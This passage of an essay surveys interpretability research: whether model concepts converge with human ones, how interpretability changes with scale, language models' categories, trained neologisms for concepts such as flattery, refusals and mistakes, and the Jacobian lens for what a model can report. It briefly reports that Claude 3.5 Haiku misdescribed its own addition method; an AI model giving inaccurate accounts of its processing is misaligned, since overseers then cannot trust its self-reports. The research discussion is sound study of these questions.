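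*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately trained models have similar representations but rejects Huh and colleagues' Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a set of events, each with some probability. The 2026 paper objects that such a reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

Even if the convergence is real, models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Different Go programs share the blind spot about rings of stones, and separately trained image classifiers share patterns that people can't see. Models could also become more alike while becoming less like people. We should expect this on the falling part of Olah's curve if superhuman systems all find the same better concepts.

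*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) suggests a way to compare models with human brains. If larger and more capable models represent reality more closely, and brains represent it too, those models should match brain activity better. For vision, Linsley and colleagues' results with monkeys support this prediction for models up to about 70% accuracy and contradict it above that.

### Language models and game networks

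Dictionary features in language models are considered readable mostly because of comparisons with neurons in the same model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new edition of a 2024 Anthropic study, compares 100 random features of Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict new activations. The predictions were much better for features. Like the chess players' ratings of features in Leela's network, this is evidence that dictionaries help with interpretation, but not that stronger models have clearer concepts.

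Automatic scoring also makes comparisons over time difficult. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that in the usual procedure, one language model describes a feature and a model then predicts the feature's activations from the description. If researchers use a better explainer for each new generation of models, scores can rise even though the features are no clearer. A description that lets a language model predict a feature's activations may also be too long or subtle for a person to use.

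*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares six language models by tracing circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task. The difficulty of interpreting the models depended more on their type of attention than on their size, and it didn't rise or fall steadily with size. In models with grouped-query attention, where several attention heads share part of their computation, one or two heads accounted for most of a circuit's effect, and removing them cleanly disabled it. In models of similar size without this sharing, the circuits were more spread out and depended more on the particular input. The sharing was introduced for speed, so any gain in interpretability was unintended.

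The clearest improvement with scale comes from models designed to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds a concept module to two kinds of language model and trains them across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. All four of its interpretability measures improved as compute increased. But models designed to use a layer of concepts may improve for reasons that don't apply to ordinary models. Still, the result shows that scale need not make a model harder to interpret, which somewhat supports Hubinger's doubts about the final decline.

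There seems to be no comparable study of game networks. The snapshots of AlphaZero's training show only that many known human concepts became easier to locate as it got stronger. Chess would suit such a study because Elo ratings extend past human level. Researchers could train dictionaries on several snapshots of Leela's network, from beginner to its strongest version, and ask players to predict where randomly chosen features will be active.

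### How much of the curve anyone has observed

Nobody seems to have observed the first dip in interpretability, from very simple models to confused ones of middling strength. The 835 vision models start at about 60% accuracy on ImageNet, so none is as simple as a linear regression. In the network that the team followed through training, interpretability rose at the start, but an untrained network differs from a simple model that works.

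There is evidence that models become more humanlike as they get stronger, since their match with monkey neurons improves for a long stretch. There is much less evidence that they become easier to interpret: the SemanticLens result for convolutional networks, the early jump in interpretability during training, one pair of vision transformers, and Olah's experience with AlexNet and InceptionV1. In the larger comparisons, interpretability stays flat or declines as accuracy increases.

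The evidence best supports a fall in interpretability as models get stronger, but the fall starts too early to be the one Olah expected beyond human level. The match with monkey neurons peaks at about 70% accuracy, which is below human level, and interpretability in the training experiment peaks far below human level. At that stage, reliance on backgrounds, features that cover large areas, and units that respond to several things each explain the fall better than the discovery of superhuman concepts does.

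The part of the curve that matters most for superhuman systems, far above human level, is almost untested, so Olah could still be right or wrong about what happens to concepts there. Of the networks that Linsley and colleagues compared with human accuracy, 111 performed at human level and only four did better, all from the same family. The task was attaching ImageNet's labels to photographs, and the human standard came from five participants.

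## Language models: their categories, and new words for their concepts

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model learns from human text, so it may have copied the concepts it shares with us. It can also answer questions about its concepts, which no chess network can do. Both differences should make language models easier to interpret, but a model's answer may not describe the concept it uses.

### Robins, penguins and squashes

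In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they consider an orange a very typical fruit and a squash a poor example of one. Prototype theory, which grew out of this work, holds that people organise a category around its most typical members, not around features that all members share. Exemplar theory, a rival account, holds that people compare new cases with instances they remember. In 1978 Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found that membership itself is also a matter of degree. People are sure that a dress is clothing, but less sure about a plaster.

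In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared people with more than 40 language models, using ratings from these studies of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They looked at each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it. This limited them to models with open weights, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

They first tested whether the models group items as people do. They used k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar items together, to sort each model's embeddings into as many groups as there are human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups from each model's best layer scored about 0.55. Larger models had no clear advantage. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size.

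The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding is to that of its category name, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item is. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most of the text-generating models. The layers that separated the categories best matched the typicality ratings less closely than the models' input embeddings did.

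This is good evidence that closeness to the word "bird" doesn't measure how typical a bird is. It is weaker evidence that the models have no concept of typicality, because they could represent it along another direction, which a probe might find. A model might also answer correctly if asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird. Shani and colleagues studied embeddings, not answers to such questions.

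### What a tidier category leaves out

Putting a penguin in the category "bird" saves effort but loses detail about penguins. To measure this trade-off, Shani and colleagues give each way of grouping items a score, where lower is better:

L = I + β·D

I is the number of bits of information about an item's identity that come from knowing its group. For n items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, I = log₂ n − (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + …)/n. I is low when the items are in a few large groups. D is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, so D is low when the groups are tight. The weight β was 1 in their comparison.

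Suppose each of a model's embeddings were a single number: 0 for robin, 1 for sparrow, 6 for penguin, 8 for trout, 9 for salmon and 10 for cod.

| Groups | I | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow, penguin / trout, salmon, cod | 1.00 | 3.78 | 4.78 |
| Robin, sparrow / penguin, trout, salmon, cod | 0.92 | 1.54 | 2.46 |

The second grouping has a much better score, although it puts the penguin with the fish.

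In the real data, the k-means groups scored lower than the human categories, no matter how many groups the researchers asked for. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less compact categories that help them reason flexibly.

As the example suggests, k-means may have scored better simply because it looks for the groups with the smallest D, and D is part of the score. Human categories were never fitted to a model's embeddings, so they would probably have scored worse whatever language models were like. K-means also drew the boundaries between its groups, and the model may never use those boundaries. For a fairer comparison, researchers could arrange the same items by people's own judgements of similarity, run k-means on that arrangement, and check whether the human categories still score worse by as much.

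Even a fair comparison of this kind couldn't show that a tidier category is sharper, because L doesn't include an outcome to predict. Typicality helps predict some outcomes but not others. Someone who knows that penguins are unusual birds will be less confident that they fly, so a category without this information predicts flight worse, however compact it is. A biologist's concept of a bird ignores typicality, since a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is. It predicts anatomy and ancestry better than the everyday concept does, so it is sharper for those purposes, but it is less useful for predicting things like flight.

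People's judgements are the only standard for what counts as "furniture", so the category has no equivalent of the biologist. Tidiness also had no apparent connection with ability, since Shani and colleagues found no correlation between the models' L scores and their results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

### The case for new words

If a model's concept differs from the human one, calling it by the human name can mislead. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest a new name for such a concept, for instance "sentiment" with a small M for "machine". The name would remind researchers that the concept overlaps with human sentiment and that they still have to find out where it differs.

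They argue more generally that existing vocabulary can't express machine concepts and that people should invent words for them. A useful word needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would be too specific to be much use, while "thing" applies to almost everything and conveys very little. The learner must also be able to grasp the concept, which is why they consider top grandmasters, who learned from example positions, good students for AlphaZero's concepts.

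Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also reject the idea that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow. They expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, since such systems by definition do things that people don't know how to do. But superhuman ability doesn't by itself justify that expectation, because older versions of Stockfish played chess better than any person using only concepts that people already had.

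The opposing view is that a long enough description in ordinary words is sufficient. One of Kim's examples, the Korean word *jeong*, gives this view some support. The word means an affection that is more than liking and less than love, is never romantic and develops only with time. Kim's explanation takes only a few sentences and gives an outsider a fair idea of when the word applies, though she says that really understanding it requires knowing a great deal about Korean culture.

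Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that a short word replaces a long description and also combines easily with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to name a concept that people already understand. But, as they acknowledge, people can refer to a concept without understanding it, so somebody still has to find out what the new word means.

### Training a word and asking for its definition

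One way to find out is to ask the model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. Their method has four steps:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary, and start its embedding as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single".
2. Collect questions that end with a request for an answer of the new kind. Pair each question with a response that has the concept and an ordinary response that lacks it.
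3. Adjust the new word's embedding until the model favours the responses that have the concept. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.
4. Ask the model what the word means. Then put its definition in place of the word and measure whether the answers still have the concept.

The researchers call the last step plug-in evaluation. They score a word or definition by how far it moves the model from its ordinary behaviour towards the training examples:

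score = (x − b)/(t − b)

Here x is the measurement with the word or definition, b is the measurement for ordinary answers, and t is the measurement for the training examples.

In an early, informal experiment, researchers trained a new word on answers about one sentence long. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". They took this for a failure, but when they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. That is 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the research, adds that asking Gemma directly for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone.

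Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym, because it works on models but to people it seems unrelated. They then tested seven concepts more systematically, training each word on 2,100 examples and testing it on 100 new questions. To get longer definitions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the replies into a set of instructions.

| Answers that are or contain | New word | Long definition | First synonym |
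|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Many uses of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Mistakes | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words worked well except for long answers. Most single synonyms worked badly, but the long definitions did surprisingly well, given that nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words.

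But a high score doesn't guarantee that a definition is right. The definition of the word for mistaken answers contained instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters, leave answers unfinished or refuse to engage. Following these instructions produces bad answers, which may be why the score exceeds 100%. A false date in an otherwise sensible answer is a very different kind of mistake, but the score measures only how wrong the answers are, not what kind of mistake they contain.

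Gemini may also have inferred some of the definitions from Gemma's behaviour, because Gemma's replies to the twelve questions can display the concept as well as describe it, for instance by being short or flattering. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the word for frequent uses of "like". A control could give Gemini only Gemma's answers to unrelated questions, produced with the new word in the prompt, and have it write definitions from those. If these definitions scored just as high, Gemma's own descriptions would have contributed little.

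Plug-in evaluation tests whether a model can use a definition, but testing whether people can easily interpret the concept requires human readers. Researchers could show people the definition and two new answers, only one of which the model wrote in response to the word, and ask which one that was. "Lack" would probably fail this test, although the word changes the behaviour of two different models.

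### Ordinary words against new ones

In four of the table's seven rows, the long definition did at least as well as the new word, which supports the view that ordinary language is enough. But all seven concepts began as brief English instructions to the model that wrote the training examples, so a good description was bound to exist, and the experiment could show only whether Gemma would produce one. Teaching a model human concepts and then recovering them is much easier than extracting a concept that people lack.

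Another experiment by Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine-only concept. They trained a new word on answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no word for such answers and no obvious way to recognise them. Gemma produced them 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. The experiment tested whether the word could control Gemma, not whether anyone could say what it meant. A person can use the word to request such answers without knowing what makes them likely.

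Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim did learn from a word of this kind that Gemma often gives refusals its lowest ratings. They had Gemma rate several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the difference between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused, saying the ingredients might be hazardous. The effect on the ratings was small. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the request was for extremely good responses and 3.2 when it was for the opposite.

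A stronger test would need a field with independent outcomes, in which a strong model succeeds and a weaker one fails. Researchers could train a word on the difference between the two models' answers and ask the strong model to define it. They would then give one group of people examples of the answers, as Schut's team did with the grandmasters, and a second group the same examples with the definition. If the second group did better on new problems, the definition would have taught them something about the concept. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* says that nobody yet knows when self-description works. It suggests models may be worse at describing concepts that depend less on particular words, and most chess concepts are of that kind.

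### Which concepts a model can report

A definition can cover only what the model can report about its own processing, and Anthropic's researchers have begun to measure how much that is. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They developed the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words a given set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

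For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activations h_ℓ would change the activations in the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 varied prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ. The lens then scores every token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary:

scores = softmax(W·norm(J_ℓ·h_ℓ))

W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into scores for the next token, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to use a word. Each token then has its own direction in the activations.

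For example, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In the middle layers, the lens ranked "spider" near the top, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked in 70% of 50 two-step questions. The words in the lens therefore often represent steps in the model's reasoning, not just what it is about to write.

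To measure how much of a concept these words capture, Gurnee and colleagues recorded Sonnet's activations just before it answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The combination of 16 word directions that came closest to the result accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variation.

This small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. When the researchers replaced only the word part of the chosen concept with the word part of another, the second concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced only the remaining 93%, this happened in 5% of trials, though they made both changes equally large.

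The model uses some information that never reaches the part from which it reports. This doesn't mean that it contains fourteen times as much knowledge about each concept as it can report, because a percentage of variation doesn't measure knowledge. Features outside the word part also mostly track grammar and other routine details of the text.

Gurnee and colleagues showed this with passages in Spanish and other languages. They swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a question about a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model also broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. Numbers appeared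 only when the researchers asked how long a line was, and changing them altered the model's answer but not where it broke the lines.

A similar result is relevant to the sentiment neuron. When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to write, Sonnet could still classify sentiment about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero when they did this across enough layers. The distinction Sonnet uses to classify sentiment may therefore differ from the one it would describe if asked what sentiment is. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly misdescribed its method when it claimed to have carried the 1 in an addition.

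Gurnee and colleagues compare the reportable part to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who are outside Anthropic, comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and some of their questions led to changes in the research before publication. How much a model can report doesn't depend on whether the comparison is right.

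The lens is also biased toward familiar concepts, because it can output only tokens from the model's vocabulary. It splits "prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, into "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to recognise that they belong together. A concept that people have no word for might appear as loosely related words or not appear at all. At some points the researchers couldn't make sense of the top words, and they don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts without a single-token name or something they failed to recognise. Other methods describe activations in whole sentences, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that such descriptions take more resources to produce and are more likely to include details that aren't in the activations.

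A familiar word in the lens can also stand for a concept that differs from the human one. In one example, the model processed a protein's raw sequence and the lens displayed the protein's biological function. The word for that function doesn't show which patterns in the sequence led the model to it. If the model's concept of the function is sharper than biologists', the improvement may lie in those patterns, outside the part that the model can report. Researchers could test this by removing the word directions from the activations and checking whether the remainder still predicts laboratory results that the word alone does not.
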